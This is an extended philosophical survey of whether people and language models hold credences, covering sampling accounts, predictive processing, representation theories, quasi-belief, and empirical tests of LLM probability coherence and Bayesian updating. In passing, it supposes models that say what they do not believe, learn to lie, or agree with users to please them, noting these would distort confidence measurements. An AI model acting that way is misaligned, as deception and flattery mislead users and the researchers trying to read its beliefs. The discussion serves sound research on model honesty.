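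Matching in a group also doesn't show that any one person is sampling. If 70% of people always chose one light and the rest always chose the other, the group's choices would look the same. Vul and Harold Pashler therefore asked people the same questions twice, such as what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger when people waited three weeks before guessing again. If each person had simply repeated a single estimate, averaging the two guesses would not have improved accuracy.

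Icard takes this as evidence that people draw each guess from a distribution that contains more information than the guess itself. But averaging would also help someone who had one fixed estimate and reported it carelessly, because the errors would partly cancel out. The longer delay supports Icard's view somewhat, since it suggests that the second guess was partly a fresh attempt. It does not show that the variation in people's guesses corresponds to how uncertain they are.

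Other cases fit the proposal badly. If people have to guess the colour of a single throw of a die with five red sides and one green side, nearly everyone will say red, but someone who drew three samples would say green about 7% of the time. In many experiments in which adults match probabilities, young children reliably choose the more common option, even though sampling might seem the simpler strategy. Icard himself restricts the proposal. For example, he thinks a famous conjecture in computer science is likely to be true because the experts think so, not because he has imagined many worlds and found it true in most of them.

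Another difficulty is that people may sample extreme outcomes far more often than they expect them to happen, as Falk Lieder and colleagues suggested. This would make sense, because Lieder and colleagues estimate that a driver deciding whether to send a text message would need about 700 million samples at the true frequencies to have an even chance of thinking of a disaster. But suppose that a hiker sees a snake, immediately imagines that it is poisonous, and says after some thought that it is probably harmless. If her credence is her tendency to sample, she seems to have a high credence that the snake is dangerous. Icard is inclined to accept this, since the high probability explains her fright. If so, her credence partly reflects how bad a bite would be, just as the spam probabilities in Graham's filter partly reflected how much he disliked losing letters. Ramsey's method was supposed to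 separate what people expect from what they care about, but here the two are already mixed in the internal model.

### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing, a theory whose best-known philosophical advocates include Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, the whole brain works by predicting its own input. Each of the brain's many levels predicts the activity of the one below, and the lowest predicts signals from the senses. When a prediction is wrong, an error signal passes upwards and the higher level revises its prediction. The brain gives an error more weight when it treats the signal as precise, meaning low in variance.

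The ridge shows how this can amount to Bayesian inference. Suppose that the brain has already settled on 50 mm from sight, with a variance of 1, and predicts that the ridge will feel that tall. Touch reports 56 mm with a variance of 4, so the prediction error is 6. The brain should correct its estimate by a fraction of the error, equal to its own variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

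50 + (1 / (1 + 4)) × 6 = 51.2 mm

This is the same answer as before, so the ridge experiment does not favour predictive processing over any other way of doing the calculation.

Binocular rivalry raises a similar problem. When each eye sees a different picture, such as a face and a house, people usually see one picture at a time, alternating every few seconds. Hohwy and colleagues explain the switches by prediction error. While the brain accepts the face, the signals from the house remain unexplained, and they eventually cause a switch to the house. Samuel Gershman and colleagues explain the same switches by sampling, and Icard reports that their model also predicts how long each picture tends to last. Both explanations are Bayesian, but they attribute different processes to the brain.

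Colombo and colleagues suggest that predictive processing may appeal to philosophers mainly as an attractive picture of the mind. That seems too dismissive of a theory that can make predictions about nerve cells, but they have a point about the more sweeping claims. Evidence that a few perceptual processes approximate Bayes' rule does not show that everything in the mind is a prediction.

### Whose beliefs, and where are the desires?

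Advocates of predictive processing often call the brain's predictions beliefs, but it is doubtful whether they are beliefs in the everyday sense, like Anna's belief that there is cheese in the icebox. A photograph of a crater can look like a mound when it is upside down, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. It still looks like a mound to a geologist who knows that it is a crater. We would say that the geologist believes it is a crater. Her visual system treats it as a mound, but she would not bet on that, defend it or use it to plan a walk.

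In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer (2017) argues that the unconscious inferences in theories like this are inferences in the full, ordinary sense. Even if he is right, a person need not believe what their visual system infers. Icard considers a related objection to his own view, that people cannot observe or control their tendencies to sample. He replies that the credences Ramsey's method finds may be equally hidden from the person who has them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people must be aware of their credences. But Ramsey's credences summarize what the whole person would choose, whereas the assumption about light affects what the geologist sees and may not affect what she would choose once she knows about the photograph.

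The boundary is not always so clear. People usually believe what they see, and the visual system's estimate of 51.2 mm will become a person's belief if they have no reason to doubt it. Some high-level predictions, such as the expectation that a friend will be late, could simply be everyday beliefs. Whether a brain state is a belief of the person seems to depend on how widely it is available to the rest of their thinking and action, and finding that the state carries a probability does not show how widely available it is.

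Desires are harder to fit into predictive processing, which usually explains actions as a way of making predictions come true. A person reaching for a cup predicts the feeling of holding it, and the body moves until the prediction is correct. On this account, wanting the cup might be just strongly predicting that one will have it. But the first umbrella owner wants to stay dry and thinks she may well get wet. If her desire is just a confident prediction that she will be dry, it is hard to see how she differs from someone who is sure the sun will shine and leaves the umbrella at home.

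A defender could say that the brain revises some predictions when they turn out to be wrong, but holds others fixed and changes the world to match them. The umbrella owner's prediction that she will be dry would be fixed, while her prediction about the weather would follow the forecast. This reasonable answer brings back the traditional difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. The theory would then explain desires as a special kind of prediction, rather than show that people have none.

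### Must a belief obey Bayes' rule?

People seem to have credences even when those credences break the rules of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda and asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first, but it would be strange to conclude that they had no opinion about Linda. This counts against the strong view that a state must obey the rules of probability to be a credence. One might suspect more generally that following Bayesian norms is part of what it is to be a belief, since some philosophers took credences to be coherent by definition and Dennett predicts what believers will do by assuming that they are rational.

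On a weaker version, beliefs only *ought* to follow the norms, and this distinguishes them from other states. The people who misjudged Linda made a mistake, and most of them could come to see it. If the springs hold the pointer in the wrong place, they are a bad measuring device, but they are not irrational. This version is more plausible, but it needs an account of why the norms apply. The traditional argument is the one Ramsey mentioned, about bets that lose money whatever happens. Colombo and colleagues object that it depends on money always being equally valuable, which it isn't for most people. A newer argument is that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth. It depends on accuracy being what matters most about a belief, which some philosophers dispute.

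Icard's proposal creates a further problem for the weaker version. A model's chances of producing different samples automatically obey the rules of probability, as a roulette wheel's chances do. If credences are such chances, nobody needs to be told to keep them coherent. Icard therefore attributes people's mistakes to how they use their models to answer a question, and holds that the chances inside each model are coherent. For example, people tend to say that more English words end in "-ing" than have "n" as their second-last letter, although every "-ing" word also does. He suggests that they may sample the two kinds of word separately, and that "-ing" words come to mind more easily. In everyday terms, though, these people hold two opinions that cannot both be right, and the natural advice is to give one up.

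## Are a language model's probabilities about words or about the world?

It is doubtful whether the human brain holds probabilities at all. A language model certainly computes them, but it is harder to say what they are about. If a model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.9 after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", that is the probability of a word, as in the "Paris" example. It is less clear whether anything in the model is about the country itself.

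### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot called BOT. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice could casually remark that both of them knew. But in Shanahan's view the network inside BOT has dealt with a different question, which is what words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. His argument about the bare model, meaning the trained network without the program around it, runs roughly as follows:

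1. A bare language model does only one thing, which is to estimate what words are likely to follow a given text.
2. To have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to tell truth from falsehood, and so to revise what it holds in the light of evidence.
3. A system that only estimates which words follow others has nothing outside the text to check them against, so it can't do this.
4. A bare language model therefore has no beliefs about the world.

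Shanahan compares three prompts. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about history, a fact about a novel and a line of verse, but the bare model is predicting likely next words each time. Someone might say the model knows that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but this is different from knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*, which makes no sense. Likewise, Shanahan argues, knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

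The comparison doesn't show that the same processing produces all three answers. People use the same muscles to recite rhymes and to state facts, and nobody concludes from this that they lack beliefs about the facts.

Shanahan leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He thinks it makes sense to ask this about a whole chatbot, though he thinks a simple one like BOT has none. He finds the word "belief" less misleading when the system can look things up and correct itself. Adding a camera helps less than one might expect, because a model trained on a fixed set of captioned pictures may output "dog" when it has only detected a kennel. In one robot he discusses, a language model suggests steps, such as finding a sponge, and another component uses the robot's sensors to estimate which steps are possible. He is still cautious about saying that this robot has beliefs,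 because its language model learned from text rather than by talking with people in a shared world.

Many systems in use in 2026 can do much more than BOT. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software. These agents divide a job into parts, write the code, test it and change their plans when a test fails. For example, an agent might write that a function returns a sorted list, run it, get an unsorted list and rewrite the function. The test result depends on what the code does, regardless of what anyone has written about it. By Shanahan's own standard, it is much more reasonable to attribute a belief about the function to this agent than to attribute a belief about Burundi to BOT. But the standard applies to the whole system, including the tools, and only to matters that the tools can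 check. The agent may have no way to find out, for instance, whether the user's deadline is real.

### Does training on words produce only knowledge of words?

Shanahan considers whether training has produced something inside the bare model that deserves to be called belief. He replies that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. This is the most disputable step in his argument, because a system trained to do one thing may represent something else in order to do it. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave offspring, and it produced brains that keep track of fruit and leopards. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would make it easier to predict the words of a physics textbook.

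Training may also find shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it handled new sums well, and the researchers found that it was now treating numbers as positions on a circle. The training objective was the same throughout, so nobody could have told from it alone which method the network was using.

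Goldstein and Levinstein mention a less encouraging result, the "reversal curse", in which models that can complete "A is B" fail at "B is A". Someone who believes that a certain woman wrote a certain novel can normally say both who wrote the novel and what the woman wrote. A model that can answer only one of these questions seems to have stored something closer to the order of the words.

There is a further difficulty, which is that people write falsehoods. Imagine that careful writers correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia 98% of the time, and careless writers only 50% of the time. If a text reads like an atlas, so that its author is careful with a probability of 0.95, the best next-token probability for "Canberra" is

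0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.96

If it reads like a hurried quiz answer, and the probability of a careful author is only 0.2, the best value is

0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60

A network could produce both probabilities by representing that Canberra is the capital of Australia and estimating how often each kind of writer gets this wrong. Another network could produce them by representing only how each kind of writer writes, without marking Canberra as the right answer. The two networks would have the same output probabilities, but only the first would contain anything like a belief about Australia.

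Some critics think that a system with only text could never represent things in the world, such as Australia. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. They argue that the octopus wouldn't understand if one of these people described a catapult she had just invented, because it has never connected any word with a thing. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could represent, but they argue that it might form hypotheses about whatever was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that the objection doesn't apply to the many models that now take in pictures as well as text.

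### Five conditions on representation

To make progress, Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and ask whether language models meet them.

Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the state must make the thing certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that it make the thing more probable. This weaker requirement is easy to satisfy, and it does little to determine whether a state represents a word or something in the world. For example, a state that occurs when the model is about to write "Burundi" in a true sentence carries information about both the word and the country.

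Jerry Fodor added that a representation must affect what the system does. For instance, if a model has read "I ate these" and researchers switch its internal marker from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely and "apples" less likely. Fodor also required representations to interact as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. A state that represents Burundi as south of Rwanda should combine with one that represents Rwanda as south of Uganda and lead the system to treat Burundi as south of Uganda.

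According to structural theories, the relations between representations must mirror the relations between the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a few examples describing where the 1 was. The model could correctly describe directions that the examples left out, and it could also adapt when the grids were rotated. This suggests that it had learned how the directions are related, and not just a separate use for each word. However, Patel and Pavlick inferred this structure from the model's answers and did not observe it inside the network.

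Teleosemantic theories say that what a state represents depends on its function, which comes from a process of selection. For example, a toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for a language model, because it keeps the settings that reduce errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts a network in a definite direction.

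The dispute about words and the world is hardest to settle when we ask what a model's internal states have the function of tracking. A state that helped a model to write "Burundi" was useful in training because "Burundi" was the next word. One could say that its function is to track the country, since facts about the country usually explain why that word came next. But when a text named the wrong country, training favoured the wrong word. The case that the state tracks the country is much stronger if it also helps the model with maps, travel plans and arguments about borders, because all of these involve the country.

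Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They admit that the conditions for representation come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They think language models meet them much more fully, but that this still isn't enough for belief.

### Can a system that only writes act?

A belief also has to guide action. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A network might therefore represent a great deal about the world but have no beliefs, either because it has no desires or because its behaviour is too disorganised.

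They consider both representationalism, which looks for suitable internal states, and interpretationism, their name for views like Dennett's. On either view, it would be a problem if a model's behaviour had no stable direction.

Many models can only produce text, but that is not a serious obstacle to their having beliefs. A person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs, and much human work is typing anyway. Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence, because we naturally explain what an agent does by its beliefs about the code and its desire to meet the user's specification. But they raise three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier sessions, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that a small change in wording can disturb.

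The origin of the goal seems to matter least, since an employee who is told to fix a printer has beliefs about the printer no matter who wanted it fixed. Forgetting between sessions need not rule out beliefs either. People with severe amnesia have them, and some products now save notes and load them into later sessions. Instability is more troubling, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own stable beliefs. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it does not believe. Almost any answer might please somebody, so this second reply is testable only if an observer can say in advance what would please the particular user. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence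 on action inconclusive and call for more tests of how well a model's plans survive changes in the prompt.

### When researchers say that a model is confident

Researchers who evaluate language models often write that a model is 90% confident in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether these researchers mean such claims literally, whether the claims could be true, and whether the researchers' methods could establish that they are.

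They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model generally mean it literally. "Confidence" cannot just be shorthand for a next-token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and logic as well as about tokens. It might instead refer to any calibrated number, so that about 80% of the claims marked "80%" are true. That would be enough for someone who only wanted to know which answers to trust. But many researchers say they want models that honestly report their own confidence, and they worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This worry would make no sense if they thought the model had no confidence to report. The argument shows what these researchers assume, and they could be wrong.

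Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. A model that moves through a simulated building by typing commands and then describes the layout might have credences about where the rooms are, but it might also be relying on patterns in how people write about buildings. Researchers have also trained probes on models' internal activity that tell true sentences from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that this activity might reflect something other than belief, such as a desire for the claims that happen to be true, and that even if it does reflect belief, the belief might not come in degrees.

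Their strongest doubts are about measurement. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But the program draws the answer at random, so it may print 95% once and 80% the next time. Researchers can ask many times and count the answers, but then the result depends on the temperature, as it did with the weather report. It also depends on which tokens the program may draw. A common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the model gives "Fincher" 0.6, "Tarantino" 0.25 and "Coppola" 0.15, and p is 0.5, the program will print "Fincher" every time, and an observer might conclude that the model was certain.

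Keeling and Street accept that researchers can avoid these distortions by using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all the tokens. They object that nobody has explained why the frequencies should then match the model's credences. Icard's theory offers such an explanation for people, but in his theory a person samples imagined situations to reach an answer, while a language model samples the words of the answer.

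A third method is to read a credence directly from the next-token probabilities. Suppose that, after the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", a model gives 0.48 to "Yes", 0.12 to "Absolutely", 0.20 to "No", 0.15 to "Probably" and 0.05 to tokens that do not answer the question. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which here give three different credences:

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
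|---|---|---|
| Use "Yes" alone | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Add up all the ways of saying yes | 0.48 + 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Divide that total by all the ways of saying yes or no | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) | 0.75 |

Using "Yes" alone is arbitrary, since "Absolutely" means much the same here. The probabilities of the different ways of saying yes add up to 0.60, and those of saying no add up to 0.20, so the two credences do not add up to 1. Dividing each total by their sum solves that problem but ignores "Probably", which also expresses an opinion about Fincher, and it is hard to say how its 0.15 probability should count towards a credence. Rewording the question to begin with "Is it true that" may also change all the numbers.

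Keeling and Street conclude that claims about models' credences may be generally false even if models have credences. This is persuasive for claims that give precise figures, such as 75%. It is less persuasive for claims that a model is more confident of one thing than another, because a method could give the wrong numbers and still give higher ones when the model is more confident. Showing that a method does this would require independent evidence of the model's credences, such as the choices it makes.

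### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes setting aside the question of whether the beliefs are real. He says a system quasi-believes something if it would count as believing it under an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word.

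The term "quasi-belief" is useful for predicting what a system will do. An engineer may need to know whether a coding agent quasi-believes that it is working on a Linux machine or a Windows one, because this affects which commands it will use. She can investigate this without first settling what belief is, and the agent does not need to be consistent about everything. Chalmers thinks that current models behave consistently enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but lack them where their behaviour is too erratic.

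Quasi-belief also avoids Keeling and Street's worry that models may have no credences for researchers to describe. But someone still has to choose between the table's values of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.75 as the model's quasi-credence, and that choice depends on which scheme of interpretation is "appropriate".

The same issue arises with very simple systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree. Chalmers could exclude ELIZA by adopting something like Bennett's unity condition, because a short list of rules covers everything ELIZA does, but that would add a condition to the definition.

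*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which anything that can be interpreted as a believer has beliefs, from supplemented versions that require something more. The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether belief requires more, and what. Some philosophers would say consciousness, and others the right internal states. Engineers can ignore this question, but it matters to anyone asking whether a model can lie, since lying normally means saying what one does not believe, and to those who think that frustrating a creature's desires can harm it. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. People may also take "quasi-belief" to mean that the beliefs are fake, which Chalmers does not claim.

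### The network, the conversation or the character?

Even a quasi-belief has to belong to something. The trained network is the obvious candidate, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change its beliefs in response to strong evidence, and a network with fixed weights seems unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If a user says the library closes at five today, the model can use this in its later answers. But at the same moment, in another conversation, the same network may be assuming that a different library closes at nine. It would be odd to attribute all these temporary assumptions to the network as a whole.

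Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-believer with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or any piece of hardware. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. Jonathan Birch objects that no such entity persists. Different data centres may process successive steps of a conversation, he says, and all that continues is a written record. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's answer that the entity is like an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if several machines maintain it. This shows that a virtual thing can survive a change of hardware. Whether a mind can do so is more controversial, because preserving a cart only requires preserving a list.

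Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a different candidate, the character that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant. They argue that if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending and it later apologises quickly for a similar remark, the earlier episode has shaped the later one. They think such links make a mind continuous over time and can hold even when different machines produce the words. Birch had compared a change of machine to one doctor taking over another's patients. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and habits.

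They also consider a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next outburst from her beliefs and desires, or equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her ideas about how the queen behaves. The second approach also explains what happens when Roberta steps out of her role, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well.

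Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because there is no Roberta behind it. They doubt that the network has a unified psychology of its own, partly because early evidence suggests that models trained as assistants produce quite different, less human-like text outside conversations. They also argue that the character isn't a projection by the user, as Wilson the volleyball is for the castaway in the film *Cast Away*. A chatbot's answers can prove two people's predictions about its opinions wrong, whereas two people predicting Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree. They conclude that the character plausibly has a mind if Dennett's kind of interpretationism is correct. Someone who denies that the Martians' puppets have beliefs could resist this conclusion, since the network learned its patterns from human writers.

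Role-play also makes it hard to say what the believer is. Suppose a user tells a model to answer as someone who thinks the Earth is flat. It then answers that the Earth is flat, while the same network answers another user that it is round. If the network is the believer, it contradicts itself. Treating each conversation as a separate believer removes the contradiction, but then a single instruction has apparently created a convinced flat-earther. One conversation can also contain two characters who disagree, as when a user asks for a debate between a flat-earther and a geographer.

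An actor playing a ghost still walks around the furniture, and a system's actions might similarly show whether it believes what its character says. The user could give a system playing the flat-earther access to a flight-booking tool and ask for the quickest way from Sydney to Santiago. On the usual flat-earth map, with the North Pole at the centre, the direct route would be more than twice its real length and would run far into the northern hemisphere. If the system books the direct flight across the South Pacific and allows about twelve hours for it, a belief in a round Earth predicts its action better than its words do. If it rejects that flight as impossible and books one through Los Angeles, the flat-earth belief explains its actions as well as its speech. Even then, it might be reasoning about what a flat-earther would book. The user could ask it to stop playing the role and check the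 booking, but the reply might come from the helpful assistant, which is another character.

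## Testing language models by their answers and choices

A flight booking may reveal which shape of the Earth a system is relying on, but not how confident the system is in it. To measure that confidence, or credence, researchers need numbers. Suppose a researcher shows a language model a patient's age, weight and medical history, and wants to know the model's credence that the patient has chronic kidney disease. She could collect at least four different numbers.

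She could ask whether the patient has the disease and read off the next-token probability of "yes", which might be 0.30. She could ask for a percentage, and the model might write "15%". She could ask the yes-or-no question a hundred times, letting the model reason before each answer, and it might say "yes" four times. Or she could offer the model bets. Suppose it accepts a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, but declines the same bet with a prize of 4 points. If it is maximising its expected points, its credence is between 0.1 and 0.2.

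A single credence could produce most of these numbers, even though they look inconsistent. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 15% chance of having a disease will nearly always say "no" when asked whether he has it. How often she says "yes" depends on both her credence and her threshold for saying it. Answering "yes" 4% of the time is therefore not evidence of a credence of 0.04.

If the model has to answer immediately with one word, at a temperature of 1, the frequency of "yes" across runs will match the next-token probability of "yes". The two measures can differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning may vary from run to run.

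| Measure | What can change it besides the credence |
|---|---|
| Next-token probability of "yes" | Other ways of saying yes, refusals, the wording of the question |
| Stated percentage | Habits of writing certain numbers |
| Frequency of "yes" | The temperature, the threshold for saying yes, the reasoning before each answer |
| Choices between bets | What the model wants, its attitude to risk or gambling |

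Bets come closest to Ramsey's method and share its main difficulty, which is that the researcher has to know the model's preferences. The model has no obvious use for points, and it might decline a bet because its developers trained it to discourage gambling.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to turn next-token probabilities into credences, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives as(p). She does the same for all the ways of dissenting, which gives ds(p). The credence is then

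cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This rule gave 0.75 in the *Fight Club* example. Dividing by the total leaves out replies that avoid the question, which would otherwise make the credence too low. For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest a simpler version that uses only "yes" and "no". In the same example, it gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.20), or about 0.71.

Keeling and Street complained that such a rule ignores "Probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers deliberately, because they treat a hedge as the model's comment on its own confidence. Someone who says "I am certain" ought to have a high credence, but nobody could use the credence to check this if such comments helped to determine it. This reason is sensible, but it leaves a problem with models that hedge or refuse most of the time. If a model gives 0.015 to "yes", 0.005 to "no" and 0.98 to refusals, the formula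 again gives 0.75, although the model would hardly ever give either answer.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think that every language model has credences for the formula to measure. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. If developers have trained a network only to predict text, the function of its internal states is to get the next token right, and a false representation can do that when the text contains the same falsehood. They conclude that such a network generally has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training on people's ratings may change this, because raters can reward true answers and so give the internal states the additional function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they think is true.

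The formula produces a number for both kinds of network, so a result of 0.75 is no evidence that a model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also say that the method would fail for a model that had learned to lie. A model that had learned to agree with its users would pose a similar problem, because its probability of assenting would partly reflect what the user wanted to hear. Like Skinner's definition of belief, the formula starts from the probability of a response, and a response can have causes other than belief.

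### A Dutch book against incoherent credences

A researcher can check whether the numbers from any of these measures obey the rules of probability. The traditional argument for caring about this is that an agent whose numbers break the rules can accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. An agent that gives 0.6 both to rain and to no rain will consider $0.60 a fair price for each ticket. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1, losing $0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

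Credences that are too low also guarantee a loss. If the agent gives 0.4 to each possibility, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for $0.80 and collect $1. The agent can avoid a certain loss on these two tickets only if its credences add up to 1.

The argument holds even if the agent never meets a bookmaker. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but the agent values them at $1.20 because it considered them one at a time. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a more practical example. Companies increasingly let programs act on a model's probabilities, for instance by flagging a claim when a probability passes some threshold. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 that it doesn't, the program's action will depend on how somebody phrased the question.

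However, a model's probabilities can be coherent but uninformative, as they would be if it gave 1/3 to each of three possibilities whatever the evidence.

### Do the probabilities add up?

Freedman and Toni (2026) say in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that their research from the previous year suggested that language models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic rules of probability. One of those earlier tests checked whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

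Li and colleagues tested this rule in detail on two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a "typed-decision" model, which answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model. They rescaled its next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, which is nearly the same as the simple version of the Minimal Assent Connection. They also asked the model to state its probabilities.

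Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each label, they separately asked the model "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" This produced 480 pairs of answers.

| Measure | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
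|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, next-token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's next-token probabilities add up to 0.264 less than 1 on average, and its stated probabilities add up to 0.054 more than 1. A bookmaker would usually profit by buying tickets from an agent that traded on the next-token probabilities and by selling them to one that traded on the stated ones. Both sets of probabilities come from the same network, so at least part of the incoherence must come from how researchers extract the numbers. It would therefore be rash to call either set the model's credences.

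Seventy percent of the stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. Jev came closest to coherence, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Random variation between identical requests would explain only about a fifth of its errors on the negation pairs.

These results come from one wording of each question, and rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the logic stays the same. Li and colleagues also switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering. They mention another 2026 study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, so the errors may be much smaller in stronger models.

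### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A person's credences should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' next-token probabilities do this. In one of its examples, a speaker names a favourite author. Suppose a model at first gives "William Shakespeare" twice the probability of "Jane Austen", and gives the remark "I prefer reading social observers" six times the probability when the speaker has named Austen as when the speaker has named Shakespeare. If the remark comes before the name, then by Bayes' rule the odds should move by a factor of 6, from 2 to 1 for Shakespeare to 3 to 1 for Austen. A model that moves only to even odds has changed in the right direction, but by a factor of 2 instead of 6.

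Imran and colleagues compare the logarithms of these factors:

expected change = ln(likelihood ratio) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

observed change = ln(new odds) − ln(old odds) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes over 6,460 comparisons. It is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when they fall on a rising straight line. The reported coefficients range from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size.

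The coefficient does not measure whether the changes are large enough. A model whose changes were always 40% as large as they should be on the logarithmic scale would score a perfect 1. The models' changes were on average only about 30% to 48% as large as Bayes' rule required, and they were in the right direction only 64% to 76% of the time. An earlier study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study reached a different conclusion from theirs because it measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation.

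The changes may also not be changes of belief. The speaker who prefers Austen is not real, and a network might pass the test by learning which remarks tend to appear together in print. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt whether token probabilities match the states that guide a model's actions. They tested only networks trained solely to predict text, and according to Hofweber and colleagues, such networks generally have no beliefs to update. The results are good evidence that larger networks predict text more consistently, but weaker evidence about credences.

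### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take an approach closer to Ramsey's. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, that degree of belief should affect the percentage the model states, its advice about testing and the bets it accepts. An observer who has seen some of these responses should be able to infer the degree of belief and predict the others.

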